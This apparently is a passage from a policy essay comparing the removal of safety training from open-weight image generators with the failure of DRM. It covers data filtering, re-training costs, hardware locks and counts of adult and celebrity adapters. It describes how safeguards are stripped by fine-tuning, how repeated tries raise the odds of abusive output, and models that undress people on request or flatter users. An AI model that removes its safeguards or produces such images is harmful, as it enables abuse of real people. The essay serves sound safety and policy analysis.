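The model trained without any pictures the classifier called unsafe still produced unsafe results 16.6 percent of the time. In case the classifier had missed some, the researchers trained again using only pictures that four different classifiers all rated safe. This removed nearly 15 percent of the supposedly clean collection, but the rate fell only to 13.6 percent. Friedrich and colleagues think the remaining unsafe results come largely from the model's ability to compose unsafe pictures out of individually safe ones. The text encoder also contributes, since replacing it with one trained for safety lowered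 the rate from 16.6 to 9.6 percent.

Fine-tuning on a small set of attractive, entirely safe pictures then undid much of the benefit. The cleanest of the four models in that test rose by 8.7 points, more than any other, but remained the safest. More realistic pictures may explain part of this rise, and may also do so for newer released models.

The exact percentages depend on the classifier. For the model trained without unsafe pictures, they ranged from about 9 to 19 percent across the four classifiers, but on all four it scored as safer than the models trained on unsafe pictures. None of the classifiers measures whether a picture is illegal.

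### A harmless stand-in

Creţu and colleagues asked whether removing pictures of children from the training data would stop a model from producing CSAM. They used a child wearing glasses as a harmless substitute for CSAM. "Child" was the concept to filter out, and the glasses represented what the model could still learn.

The first difficulty was finding the pictures of children to remove. The researchers compared more than 20 automatic detection methods. The best found 94 percent of these pictures, but it also flagged 35 percent of the pictures that showed no child. If 7 percent of a two-billion-picture collection shows children, a detector that misses 6 percent of those leaves 8.4 million in the collection.

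The researchers then trained models from scratch on two public collections, one of 2.3 million pictures and one of 34 million, with and without filtering, and asked people to judge the results. Filtering made the combination harder to obtain, but at most 12 tries were needed for a 95 percent chance of getting it. The models trained on filtered data also drew children as noticeably older, so the number of tries doesn't measure the filter's full effect.

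Filtering also affected innocent pictures. One filtered model had more trouble drawing playgrounds, and the prompt "mother" produced older women, presumably because the filter had removed so many pictures of mothers with young children.

Creţu and colleagues imitated a perfect filter by using a cartoon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 had finished training. None of their prompts produced the character. But further training largely undid the effect of filtering and could even add a concept that was absent from a model's original training data.

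The paper concludes that current filtering offers limited protection to closed models and none to open ones. "None" is fair if someone is willing to re-train the model, but too strong if they only type prompts, because filtering makes the picture as hard to get by prompting an open model as a closed one. A child with glasses is also an imperfect stand-in for CSAM, which is a more complex combination that a model might be worse at producing.

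### How many tries?

Creţu and colleagues measure difficulty by the number of tries a person needs. If each try succeeds with probability r, the chance that n tries all fail is (1 − r)ⁿ. The measure is the smallest n for which

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ α

where α is the required chance of at least one success. Take α = 0.95 and an invented success rate of r = 0.2. Thirteen tries give a 94.5 percent chance and fourteen give 95.6 percent, so n is 14. If a safeguard cuts the success rate tenfold, to r = 0.02, n rises to 149.

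Black Forest Labs reported roughly a tenfold advantage for FLUX.2 over other popular open-weight models. If a tenfold reduction lowers the chance of getting an abusive picture from 20 percent to 2 percent per try, a user needs 149 tries instead of 14 for a 95 percent chance of success. At five seconds per picture, that takes about 12 minutes instead of 70 seconds. A company that sees 149 such attempts on its own servers can close the account. Nobody monitors attempts on a home computer, so the reduction delays a determined user there by only about 11 minutes. It is much more effective against someone who gives up after three tries, whose chance of success falls from 49 percent to 6 percent.

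Making a picture hard to obtain would take a far larger reduction. Creţu and colleagues suggest that a developer could choose how long it should take to get the picture, such as 20 years. At five seconds a picture, 20 years allows about 126 million tries, so the success rate would have to be roughly one in 42 million. For an open-weight model, they would also want re-training to take about as much effort as training a model from scratch.

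The formula assumes that tries are independent, but real tries are not. Suppose one prompt in five always works and the other four never do. The average success rate is 0.2, but someone who repeats a bad prompt 14 times fails every time, while someone who has found the good one needs only one try from then on. People also learn from failure. In the glasses experiment, using earlier results to improve the prompts cut the number of tries from 12 to 9 for one model and from 9 to 7 for the other. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing models than for predicting how many tries a particular person will need.

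### The cost of teaching an ability again

A defender of filtering can reply that teaching a model something new still takes work, whereas a suppressed ability may come back during training on something else. The best evidence for this comes from language models.

O'Brien and colleagues removed material related to biological threats from the training text of language models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their stronger filter discarded 8 to 9 percent of the documents, with no apparent loss of general ability. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on the missing subject, more than ten times as many as the best safeguards added after the main training. Training on Wikipedia articles did not restore the missing knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of the later safeguards. In this respect the filtered language models did much better than the image models in *No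 Safe Dose*.

Rathi and Radford filtered medical text by removing individual words or parts of words instead of whole documents. Their largest model was about as good at medical text as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent was only about one-thirtieth. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because safeguards often get harder to maintain as models improve. *DETER* (2026) uses filtering as its main point of comparison and examines whether developers could instead use the excluded material to make a model harder to fine-tune on that subject.

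Image models also provide some support, as Okawa and colleagues found that fine-tuning was generally not enough to give their small models a capability they lacked.

But a cost ten times higher may still be low. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) filtered the training data of models that work with protein sequences instead of ordinary language. Restoring the lost performance cost more for larger models, but even the largest needed only about $80 of computing time. They also estimate that someone who already had suitable data could reverse the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100.

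O'Brien and colleagues largely accept this point about computing. They write that anyone who can run 100 steps of training can almost certainly run thousands. They expect getting good training data to be harder, and note that their biology material came from a larger set of datasets and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make. Casper and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, consider it unclear how much of an obstacle getting the data is.

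According to Casper and colleagues, the effects of filtering seem to last when developers remove a whole field of science or engineering, but not when they target toxic language, a willingness to answer harmful requests or a narrow scientific topic. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small set of documents, than on general tendencies, which don't depend on any particular document.

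Like precise knowledge, the ability to draw nudity seems to depend heavily on examples, judging by the results in *No Safe Dose*. But good texts on specialist biology are scarce and take experts to assemble, while pictures of people are among the most common things on the internet. The data obstacle that O'Brien and colleagues hope for is therefore probably lower for an image generator.

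## Do the reasons DRM failed apply to a trained model?

DRM's record is evidence about image generators only if the causes of its failure also apply to trained models. Xing's exposed key and the DVD's weak cipher were mistakes that a later designer can avoid, so they aren't relevant here. But some computer scientists argued around 2000 that DRM would have failed even without such mistakes, and their reasons may also apply to open-weight models.

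### A flaw no cipher could fix

In November 1999, Schneier listed the faults of the DVD scheme but wrote that even if everything else were perfect, "the scheme could never work". A computer has to unscramble a film to show it, so at some point its memory holds both the unscrambled film and the key. The owner can use a debugger, a tool for pausing a program and looking inside it, to copy either one.

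Companies tried to prevent this by obfuscation, which means rewriting a program to do the same job in a way that is very hard to follow. Schneier thought this delayed attackers by only a couple of weeks. He said the scheme would work if the unscrambling and display both happened inside a device that nobody could open, but he called tamperproof hardware "largely a myth". Hardware has since held up better than that phrase suggests. The Xbox One lasted twelve years, though someone did eventually get in, as he predicted.

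A designer might conceivably hide a key in a program so well that nobody could extract it. That wouldn't protect the film, because the player still has to show the film to be of any use.

### What the obfuscation proof shows

In 2001, Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that no method can obfuscate every program to a demanding standard, under which people can learn nothing from the obfuscated code that they couldn't learn by running it and looking at the results. They proved this by constructing a program that no method can obfuscate to that standard.

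In simplified form, the program contains two long secret numbers, *a* and *b*. It returns *b* if given *a*, and 0 if given any other number. It also accepts other programs as input, runs each one on *a*, and prints its secrets if the result is *b*. Someone who can only try inputs will almost certainly never guess *a*, and so can't write a program that passes this test. But someone who has a copy of the program, however scrambled, can give it to itself as input. Obfuscation has to leave the program working, so the copy passes the test and the program prints its secrets.

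Some readers thought this result settled the argument about DRM. sl956 called it "the mathematical proof of the impossibility of a software-only DRM system" in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, a March 2002 post on the technology site Slashdot. dmolnar cautioned that same month that the result need not apply to the programs people want to obfuscate in practice, as quoted by Daw (2002) in *crypto question*, a post to a cryptography mailing list.

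The proof rules out only a universal method, so a designer might still be able to hide the key in one particular player. It also doesn't rule out weaker standards, such as indistinguishability obfuscation. Under that standard, if two equally long programs do the same thing, nobody can tell which one an obfuscated version came from. Garg, Gentry and four colleagues proposed a way to achieve this in 2013, and *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation* (Barak, 2016) surveys the burst of research that followed. Such obfuscation remained impractical. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for keeping control of AI models after publishing them, reports "severe scalability and performance issues".

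The theorem therefore explains little of what happened to DRM, whose designers used much cruder methods that people broke with ordinary debugging. It is even less relevant to safety training, which isn't meant to hide anything.

### One copy is enough

Schneier also noted that a single clever person could write a program for everyone else to use. Four Microsoft engineers, Biddle, England and two colleagues, developed this point in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), although their employer sold DRM. Their paper appeared at a DRM workshop held by the ACM, a society of computer scientists, according to *Microsoft examines the Darknet*, a news item from the time. They used "darknet" to mean every way of sharing files without permission, from discs passed around a school to networks such as Gnutella.

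"The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" assumes that some users will get any widely distributed work in a form they can copy, that people will copy it if they can and if it interests them, and that fast connections link those people.

So the speed of sharing can matter more than the strength of the lock. If one person in 100,000 can break a lock, and people share files only within separate groups of 50, then only one group in 2,000 contains such a person, and the other groups get no copy. If the groups overlap, the same copy can eventually reach all of them. Biddle and colleagues concluded that even a weak lock works well among isolated groups, but that sophisticated DRM is useless if copies reach everyone at once.

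They also wrote that a good design limits the damage from a break: what someone learns by breaking one device doesn't help them break others, and the vendor can update devices already in people's homes. They thought it was easier to tie a program to one computer than to protect a film, because the program only has to be hard to modify, while a film player must also hide secret information. Even so, all the software copy protection deployed by then had been broken.

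They advised sellers that a locked song competes with a free copy that does more, so stronger locks could reduce sales. They expected sellers to do better by being cheap and convenient. In 2002, downloading a film without permission was so slow that most people would rather pay a few dollars to rent it.

### Five conditions

Taken together, these arguments suggest that a restriction on something people have at home will probably fail, and fail widely, under five conditions:

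1. The user holds everything needed to get round it.
2. The defender cannot change it after release.
3. One success can be copied to everyone.
4. Enough people want what it withholds.
5. No easier substitute exists.

The first reason comes from Schneier, and most of the others come from Biddle and colleagues. Their remarks on film rental are relevant to the fifth reason. So is the example of HDCP, whose master key probably stayed secret for so long because pirates had an easier way to get films.

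| Condition | DVD and Blu-ray discs | Hardware-protected streaming | Open-weight image generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user holds everything needed | Yes, the disc and player contain the film and the keys | Partly, since the keys are in a protected part of the processor and each film needs a licence from a server | Yes for running and re-training the model, but the ability to draw some things may be missing |
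| The defender cannot change it after release | Yes for discs already sold, though new Blu-ray discs can exclude leaked keys | No, the operator can revoke a device or withhold a licence | Yes, the developer can only change the next model |
| One success can be copied to everyone | Yes, both the film and the program that opens other discs | Yes for a film, but a device's keys work only until the operator revokes them | Yes, though an adapter fits only certain models and needs a suitable computer |
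| Enough people want it | Yes | Yes | Varies by model, and a few people can do serious harm |
| No easier substitute exists | Largely true of early DVDs | Often false, since the film may leak from a disc or a weaker device | Often false, since other models may have weaker safeguards or none |

Some of these conditions matter more than others. A streaming service has far more control than a film studio selling discs, yet its films still reach pirate sites, because one copy from one device is enough. Image generators meet the second condition as fully as DVDs do. They differ from DVDs mainly in what the user may lack and in how easily the user can switch to an alternative.

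Nobody seems to have argued in print that safety training will fail as DRM did, or that it won't. Cheng and colleagues, who want owners to be able to charge for published models and enforce rules on their use, come closest. They write that any solution must exploit properties unique to machine learning "rather than adapting existing software protection paradigms". This is a judgement about how to design protections for models, and it leaves open whether DRM's failure is evidence about safety training.

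### Nothing to find

Someone breaking DRM has to find something hidden, such as the key in Xing's player or the flaw in the Xbox One's chip. Re-training an image generator doesn't require such a search, because the developer publishes the weights in a usable form. Black Forest Labs even advertises how easy its models are to fine-tune. The person re-training the model doesn't need to know which weights hold the safeguard either, because training adjusts whichever weights reduce the error.

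If a cipher is sound, attackers searching for the key also can't tell whether they are getting closer, because a 128-bit key with 127 correct bits is as useless as a random one. In a neural network, by contrast, a slight change to a weight usually changes the picture slightly, and training can calculate which way to move each weight. Developers rely on this to train the model, and they can't publish the weights without giving everyone else the same method. Cheng and colleagues give a related reason why the usual obfuscation techniques don't work well here. A designer can tangle the branches of an ordinary program or add false ones, but a network is a continuous calculation.

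They also describe the simplest lock on a published model, a check that runs the model only if the user has permission. The user can delete this check as easily as an external filter. Their ideal is a check so entangled with the model that removing it would destroy what the model had learned. The self-destructing defences for language models have a similar aim, but further training has defeated those that researchers tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that, in general-purpose AI systems, training on dozens of examples can undo current tamper-resistant methods within minutes.

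Users can also easily tell whether a safeguard has been removed. Biddle and colleagues made this point about two kinds of hidden mark in films and songs. If every player checks for a mark, a pirate can keep altering the file until a player accepts it, but if only the publisher can read the mark, the pirate can never be sure of having removed it. A safeguard in an image generator resembles the mark that every player checks, because the user can test it by asking for a forbidden picture.

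Cheng and colleagues put the other kind of mark into language models by training them to give particular answers to secret questions, so that an owner could later recognise a copy. When they embedded up to about 2,000 such question-and-answer pairs, at least half survived ordinary fine-tuning. A trained behaviour can evidently be fairly durable under such fine-tuning. Someone who doesn't know the questions will also find it hard to check whether they have removed the mark. Safety training cannot rely on secret questions, because it has to respond to requests that users actually make.

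The developer also can't recall an open-weight model after releasing it. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which runs on its own servers. After outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous one. It couldn't have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

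Being unable to recall a model matters more than being unable to recall a disc. People who crack a DVD player's copy protection still need each new film from the studio, which can try to lock the next one better. But once someone has removed an image generator's safety training, they need nothing more from its developer and can keep making new pictures for as long as they have a computer that runs it.

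### A perfect film and an altered model

A decrypted film is a perfect copy, but a re-trained model may produce worse images than the original, and the ability someone wants may be missing altogether. Software companies used to give away trial versions of their programs. If a trial version contains the "save" function but blocks it, one small change restores it for everyone. If the company left the function out, somebody has to write it. Safety fine-tuning is closer to blocking the function, and data filtering is closer to leaving it out. However, the analogy overstates the protection filtering gives, because an image generator, unlike a trial program, can sometimes assemble a missing ability from things it learned separately.

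An adapter that removes safety training also has a narrower reach than DeCSS, which could decrypt thousands of films. An adapter made for one image generator generally won't work on another with a different design. In this respect, removing safety training resembles cracking Denuvo, which hackers have to do again for each game. But someone who has fine-tuned one model can reuse the general procedure on the next, because it hardly changes between models.

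Once an adapter exists, it is easy to pass on. Biddle and colleagues thought the size of a file strongly affected how much people shared it. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 4 billion parameters takes up 8 gigabytes. An adapter with 1.6 percent as many parameters, as in the earlier LoRA example, takes up 128 megabytes. That is about a fifth the size of a film compressed to fit on a CD, and people were already swapping such films in 2000.

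The biggest difference is probably that image generators have closer substitutes than films do. Someone who wants to watch *The Matrix* won't settle for another film, so they need the DRM broken unless a copy has already leaked, but someone who wants a certain kind of picture may not care which generator makes it. If a model with no safeguards works almost as well, few people will bother to remove the safeguards from a safer one. The safer model's restrictions might then last for years despite being weak, as HDCP's master key did.

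The number of people who try to remove a model's safety training will depend on how much better the model is than unrestricted alternatives. People have little reason to retrain an average generator with many rivals, but they will have a strong reason to retrain the first open-weight model that can convincingly edit a photograph of a real person, because no other model will be able to do it. The comparison with DRM therefore fits the best models better than the rest. A developer can't count on substitutes to reduce harm, though, because people who switch to an unrestricted model can still make the pictures they wanted.

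Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, so demand for such models already exists. For image generators, even a small number of people doing this may matter. A film studio can ignore a few hundred pirates because each costs it at most a few sales, but a few hundred people making abusive images could each harm many victims. Bengio and colleagues single out highly motivated malicious actors as a concern.

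### Locking the weights to a chip

A developer could try to recover the studio's position by publishing encrypted weights that only approved hardware can use. Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024), in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, tested inexpensive ways of doing this.

Their stronger locks derive the key from a quirk of the chip, such as how many clock cycles it takes to add numbers repeatedly, or the pattern in its memory when it is switched on. They tried the encryption on a small model that sorts pictures into ten categories. With the right key, the model was correct 95.4 percent of the time, and with a wrong one 10 percent, which is no better than guessing. The security depends on which quirk is used. The memory pattern can supply more than 256 bits, but the clock count has at most 20, or about a million possible values, far weaker than even the 40-bit keys of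 CSS.

The weaker locks that Clifford and colleagues tested are a kind of fine-tuning. The researchers train a model to work normally unless someone prunes it, which means setting many of its weights to zero so it runs faster. Only some chips get the full benefit of pruning, so the developer can choose which hardware runs the model well. When the researchers re-trained some of the locked models, those locked against 50 percent pruning regained most of their accuracy after about five passes through the training data. Those locked against 5 or 25 percent pruning didn't regain the accuracy of an unlocked model. These models were picture classifiers, and the locks weren't safeguards against harmful images, but the mixed result shows that some trained restrictions are harder to reverse than others.

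Clifford and colleagues write that none of their locks provides security on its own, and that a knowledgeable attacker could get round them with enough effort. They designed the locks for stolen models and assume that the thief doesn't have the approved hardware, but every legitimate user of a publicly released model has it. The chip decrypts the weights into memory to use them, so Schneier's argument about the unscrambled film applies again. Once copied, the decrypted weights will run on any suitable computer.

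To prevent this, the decryption and the drawing would both have to happen inside a protected part of the chip. Cheng and colleagues consider this robust if the user trusts the manufacturer, but too limited for large models on the graphics processors then on sale. Clifford and colleagues list such protection in Nvidia's H100 and H200, but those are data-centre chips. A computer's main processor is more likely than its graphics processor to have this protection, but it is slower. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), a policy paper by an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites tests of DeepSeek's language models in which graphics processors were on average 12 times as fast as main processors. At that ratio, a picture that takes five seconds on a graphics processor would take a minute on the main processor.

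Another option, fully homomorphic encryption, needs no trusted chip. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and only the model's owner can decrypt the result. Cheng and colleagues estimate that it makes computation 1,000 to 100,000 times slower. A picture that normally takes five seconds to generate would then take between 83 minutes and nearly six days.

Even a perfectly sealed model gives something away each time it answers. Cheng and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, someone can train a close imitation from N authorised answers if

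N ≥ C · (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

where d measures how complex the model is, ε is the error the imitator will accept, δ is the chance of failure and C is a constant. Halving the acceptable error quadruples the number of answers needed. If a million answers allow an error of 0.1, four million allow 0.05. For a large image generator the number could be enormous, but the owner would have to limit the total somehow. The imitation would have learned only from pictures the owner permitted, but its weights would be ordinary ones that anybody could train further.

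Locked hardware would therefore put the developer in the position of a streaming service at best, and probably a worse one. When a film leaks, the service still has the rest of its catalogue, but a leak of the decrypted weights would release the whole model. The lock would have to hold on every approved device for as long as people wanted the model.

Gomes proposes leaving the weights open and building the safeguards into AI chips. Each chip would contain a tamper-proof module that keeps signed records of large training runs and periodically reports that the chip is following the rules. An offline chip could use a licence that expires unless someone renews it. Chips already in use would remain outside the system for years, and the scheme would need a few companies to cooperate, chiefly Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC. Gomes compares this with the gradual phase-out of leaded petrol and ozone-damaging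 gases, which worked even though old products stayed in use for a time.

The proposal is much better suited to regulating large training runs than to stopping people from removing safeguards. Gomes acknowledges that removing a safeguard takes negligible computing power, so it would fall far below a threshold meant for powerful new models. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover harmless fine-tuning, such as teaching a generator to draw one's dog, and a record of how much computing someone used wouldn't distinguish the two. Old chips are also a bigger problem here, because graphics cards that people already own can fine-tune the smaller generators and will still be able to do so when new cards have the module.

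### What openness would be left

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines an open-source model as one that anyone may legally use, study, modify and share for any purpose. Open-weight models often come with restrictions, and the report likens them to proprietary desktop software. In practice, people who download the weights can still do most of what that definition allows. If the weights worked only inside approved chips, users could modify a model only in ways the owner allowed and share it only with people who had the right hardware.

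Locked weights would also make a model harder for outsiders to study. The KAIST team could re-train Stable Diffusion however it liked, which allowed it to discover that training on harmless cartoons could weaken a safeguard. Locked weights would obstruct such tests, so outsiders would have to rely even more on what developers say about their own safeguards.

Open access, as Cheng and colleagues use the term, is closer to an ordinary commercial program, which people can run on their own computers without seeing how it works. In their ideal version, the user also needs the owner's permission for each answer. The user's data could stay private, but the owner could refuse permission, and a fault in the permission system could stop the model everywhere, much as Google's revocation of one certificate cut off many Android viewers in 2021.

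People with the fewest alternatives would lose the most. Clifford and colleagues warn that their locks could exclude people who can't afford approved hardware. Gomes notes that only 39 countries host public cloud regions and only 30 of those offer graphics processors, which makes downloadable models one of the few ways for other countries to build on advanced AI. But Clifford and colleagues also say a lock might persuade companies to let people run server-only models offline. Hardware locks may be more useful for slightly widening access to closed models than for restricting open ones.

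Locked models have little commercial appeal for a developer of open-weight generators. Many people download these models because they can fine-tune them, and a company that wants to prevent fine-tuning can keep its model on its own servers. If it published a locked model instead, users could switch to a rival's unlocked one, just as Biddle and colleagues expected customers to prefer an unprotected song to a protected one.

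## Which image models were stripped in practice, and did the barrier matter?

Published evidence shows many people choosing less restricted image generators, but very little about people removing the safeguards from restricted ones. Most of the models used to make AI sexual images seem never to have had a lasting safeguard in their weights. The developer of FLUX.1 Kontext and FLUX.2 has described their safety fine-tuning, but nobody seems to have published a count of versions with it removed.

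A safeguard that some people can remove may still stop others. Economists have measured a similar effect for DRM by looking at what happened to sales when a lock failed or a company removed it.

### Stable Diffusion before and after filtering

The 1.x versions of Stable Diffusion, released from August to October 2022, were trained on web images that included pornography. Stability AI, the company that released Stable Diffusion, filtered adult images out of the training data for version 2.0 that November. It appears to have let them back in for SDXL, released in July 2023, although SDXL's technical report doesn't say so.

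*Video Deepfake Abuse* compares what people did with each generation on Civitai, the most popular site for sharing image models and adapters made for adult content. It gives the number of derivative models tagged as adult and the ratio of adult derivatives to ordinary ones. Dividing the number by the ratio gives a rough count of ordinary derivatives.

| Generation | Adult pictures in the training data | Adult derivatives | Adult derivatives per 100 ordinary ones | Ordinary derivatives, estimated |
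|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | Yes | 37,075 | 49 | 76,000 |
| 2.x | Filtered out | 186 | 20 | 930 |
| SDXL | Apparently yes | 19,015 | 69 | 28,000 |

The pictures on the site follow the same pattern. Searches for three adult terms returned at least 179,000 results for 1.x and at least 300,000 for SDXL, but only 128 for 2.x.

The filtered model had the smallest share of adult derivatives of the three, whereas an unusually large share would be expected if people had set out to restore the adult content it lacked. At the 1.x ratio, its 930 ordinary derivatives would have come with about 456 adult ones. It had 186, which suggests that filtering put some people off adult fine-tuning in particular. But the much larger change is that hardly anyone fine-tuned 2.x for any purpose, with ordinary derivatives falling about 81-fold.

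Filtering may have caused much of that general loss of interest. One Reddit user quoted in *Video Deepfake Abuse* wrote that people had abandoned version 2.0 because it couldn't generate adult content. Another complained that it was also poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles, which suggests the adult filter wasn't the only reason. The researchers caution that changes in the model's architecture and in the community's taste may also have contributed.

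People could also keep using 1.x. They already had it on their computers, and the adapters they had collected for it would not necessarily work with a new model. Repairing 2.0 would have taken effort and, at best, restored something they could still do with 1.x. Few people therefore tried to overcome the safeguard, though a determined person could have, just as pirates made little use of HDCP's master key while they had an easier source of films.

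The Stable Diffusion 2.x case is weaker evidence about safety fine-tuning. Restoring a suppressed ability would probably have taken less training than teaching the model a missing one, so more people might have tried.

Alibaba's video generator Wan 2.1 is a possible counterexample. The company reported in a single sentence that it had filtered inappropriate content from all its training data. But among ten families of open-weight video generators, Wan 2.x accounted for 62 percent of the adult models on Civitai and an archive of the site, compared with 41 percent of the ordinary ones. Alibaba's filter may have been weak, and the company did not answer the researchers' questions about it. Or people may have worked on Wan because they had no better video generator to switch to, which would fit the expectation that the best models attract the most effort.

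All these figures use adult content as a stand-in for NCII, because researchers can't ethically or lawfully search for NCII itself. Much adult content shows invented people or cartoon characters. *Video Deepfake Abuse* assumes only that models popular for adult content also tend to be popular for NCII.

### Adapters for real people

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, searched Civitai for models of real people and found 34,439 that their makers had tagged "Celebrity". Between November 2022, when the site opened, and the end of 2024, users downloaded these models 14.9 million times, an average of about 433 times each. At least 80 percent were LoRA adapters. Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded them, and one account uploaded 975.

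These counts don't show how many safeguards were broken. An adapter of this type teaches a generator what one particular person looks like. Whether the generator will then draw that person naked depends on what else it can do. The makers tagged 14.5 percent of the models "sexy" and only 77 "nude", but they had a reason to avoid such tags, because Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people. Hawkins and colleagues worked from names, tags and descriptions, and didn't generate pictures to check what the models produced.

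The researchers also labelled 15,349 of the more popular models by hand, all with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in their names. Real people were the subject of 29 percent of the Flux derivatives and 7 percent of the Stable Diffusion ones. About 96 percent of these people were women.

The same exercise produced what may be the closest published figure to a count of stripped Flux models. Of the 4,358 Flux derivatives, 208 had names that advertised sexual content. These made up under 5 percent of the derivatives but 12.6 percent of Flux downloads on Hugging Face, or about 291,000 a month. However, all of the derivatives predate FLUX.1 Kontext, and Black Forest Labs had not said how much safety training its earlier text-to-image models received. We therefore can't tell how many of the 208 removed a safeguard and how many added an ability the model never had.

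Editing models have also made this way of counting less useful. To put a real person into a picture with an older generator, someone first had to train an adapter on photographs of that person. With an editing model, the user uploads one photograph. A single unrestricted editor can replace tens of thousands of adapters, and it works equally well on people nobody would make an adapter for. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of sexual deepfakes on the message board 4chan, adds that open video models can turn a single photograph into a short clip. Civitai has since banned models of real people, and users copied thousands of them to another site. But a complete ban on these adapters would not affect anyone who uses an editor.

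### Nine image editors, one request

In June 2026, Bouchaud and Semenzin tested image editors on Hugging Face for AI Forensics, a European nonprofit (*Unmoderated by Design*, 2026). The site hosts small apps, called Spaces, that let visitors run a model in their browser. The researchers identified the nine models behind the leading image-editing apps and asked each one, in plain words, to undress a person in a photograph, which was AI-generated so that the test harmed nobody. Seven complied. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026).

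The written results omit the names of the nine models and how many had received safety training. For each of the seven that complied, the developer may never have trained it to refuse, the training may have been too weak to stop a plain request, or someone may have removed the training before the model reached the app. To find out which explanation applies, a tester would have to know what safety training each developer had done and give the same request to the original release.

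The most common reason the models complied is probably that they never had safety training. *Video Deepfake Abuse* examined reports from ten video developers, and none mentioned safety fine-tuning or a similar safeguard in the weights. Black Forest Labs' own evaluation found more than ten times as many vulnerabilities in popular rival models as in FLUX.2, and nobody had removed safeguards from those rivals for the test. The audit is therefore good evidence that people can easily find an editor that will undress someone, but it provides hardly any evidence about how long a safeguard lasts. The results for the two models that did not comply are just as hard to interpret, since a model may fail because it edits badly.

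Bouchaud and Semenzin also had a language model read the code of the most popular apps in 14 categories, up to 100 in each. Among the apps that produced pictures or video, only 3 percent checked the model's output before showing it to the user, and most of those used Stable Diffusion's old safety filter. None checked the prompt or the uploaded picture. The app's author has to add these filters separately from the model, so the 3 percent figure doesn't measure what the models had learned to refuse.

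To find out what visitors wanted, the researchers put up their own image-editing apps, which returned an error message instead of a picture. They did not advertise the apps as sexual. In one week they collected 1,081 different requests, of which 73 percent were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83 percent (about 655) were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture, and 6.7 percent (about 53) concerned a minor. Recognisable people such as celebrities appeared in 3.6 percent of all requests, though the researchers couldn't tell how many of the other people pictured were real.

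Bouchaud and Semenzin regard 73 percent as a lower bound for apps of this kind, because the ones they studied weren't marketed for sexual use. The figure is probably too high as a guide to what people want from image editors in general. Someone who gets an error message may reword the request and try again, and each new wording counts as a separate request. People with ordinary photographs to fix can also use ChatGPT or Gemini, while anyone those services refuse has to look elsewhere.

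### No count for FLUX.1 Kontext or FLUX.2

FLUX.1 Kontext and FLUX.2 would be the best test, because Black Forest Labs has said publicly that it trained them to resist abuse. The total number of derivatives would not show whether that training was removed, since most derivatives presumably have harmless purposes.

A little evidence suggests that people have tried to add sexual content. *Monet* (2026), a study of open text-to-image models tailored for harmful services, cites an explicit adapter whose name indicates that it was made for the 9-billion-parameter [klein] model. This one citation doesn't show how well the adapter works or how many people use it. An adapter for drawing a sexual scene between invented adults also might not affect the restriction on undressing someone in an uploaded photograph.

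A useful count would include only derivatives that restore the suppressed behaviour. Researchers would compare each one with the original model on the same requests and measure any loss of picture quality. They could do this lawfully for many edits by using AI-generated photographs of adults, as Bouchaud and Semenzin did, but not for CSAM. They would still miss models that people share privately.

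Someone has very likely stripped the safeguards from a FLUX.2 model by now. People have made thousands of language models with their safeguards disabled, and modest further training defeats most of the image safeguards that researchers have tested. But this is an inference from other models, and we can't use it to estimate how many people use a stripped FLUX.2.

### Does one unsafe model undo everyone else's care?

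Unsafe models are already in circulation, and nobody can recall them. *Video Deepfake Abuse* still rejects what it calls the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, which holds that safeguards on a developer's own model would achieve nothing because anyone they stopped would use another one.

The history of Stable Diffusion gives the argument some support. People who disliked the filtered version could go back to an older one, and the older models have stayed in use. Stable Diffusion 1.5 still had more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face when Hawkins and colleagues wrote, over two years after its release.

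*Video Deepfake Abuse* replies that total harm depends on how many people cause it, and that many people give up when something becomes harder to do. Many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill. The paper cites research on film and music piracy in which removing links to pirated works from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent. The pirated copies stayed online, and determined users could still find them.

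It also argues that early choices have lasting effects. In December 2023, researchers found CSAM in LAION-5B, a dataset of web images, and its makers released a cleaned version the following August. By then, developers had used the original to train models that people still run. If every developer cites the others' carelessness as a reason to do nothing, the supply of such models will keep growing.

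The piracy research is a stronger argument for hosting sites to remove harmful models than for developers to train safer ones. Search engines, like hosting sites, affect how easily people find a copy, whereas safety fine-tuning affects what a model does once they have it.

A teenager also doesn't need to strip a model if somebody else offers a stripped one through a website. *Video Deepfake Abuse* cites a count of 34 providers of synthetic NCII that had more than 24 million visitors in September 2023, an average of about 700,000 each. To keep those visitors from getting such images, a safeguard would have to stop the people running the sites, who have more skill and can earn money from their work, so a few hours of re-training is a minor business expense for them.

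But safety fine-tuning may do a lot of good in apps whose developers never intended any abuse. If only 3 percent of the audited apps on Hugging Face checked their output, most developers had apparently used a model without adding any protection. In those apps, the model's own training would be the only protection against abusive pictures. A developer offering background removal would have no reason to strip that training, so it wouldn't need to resist removal.

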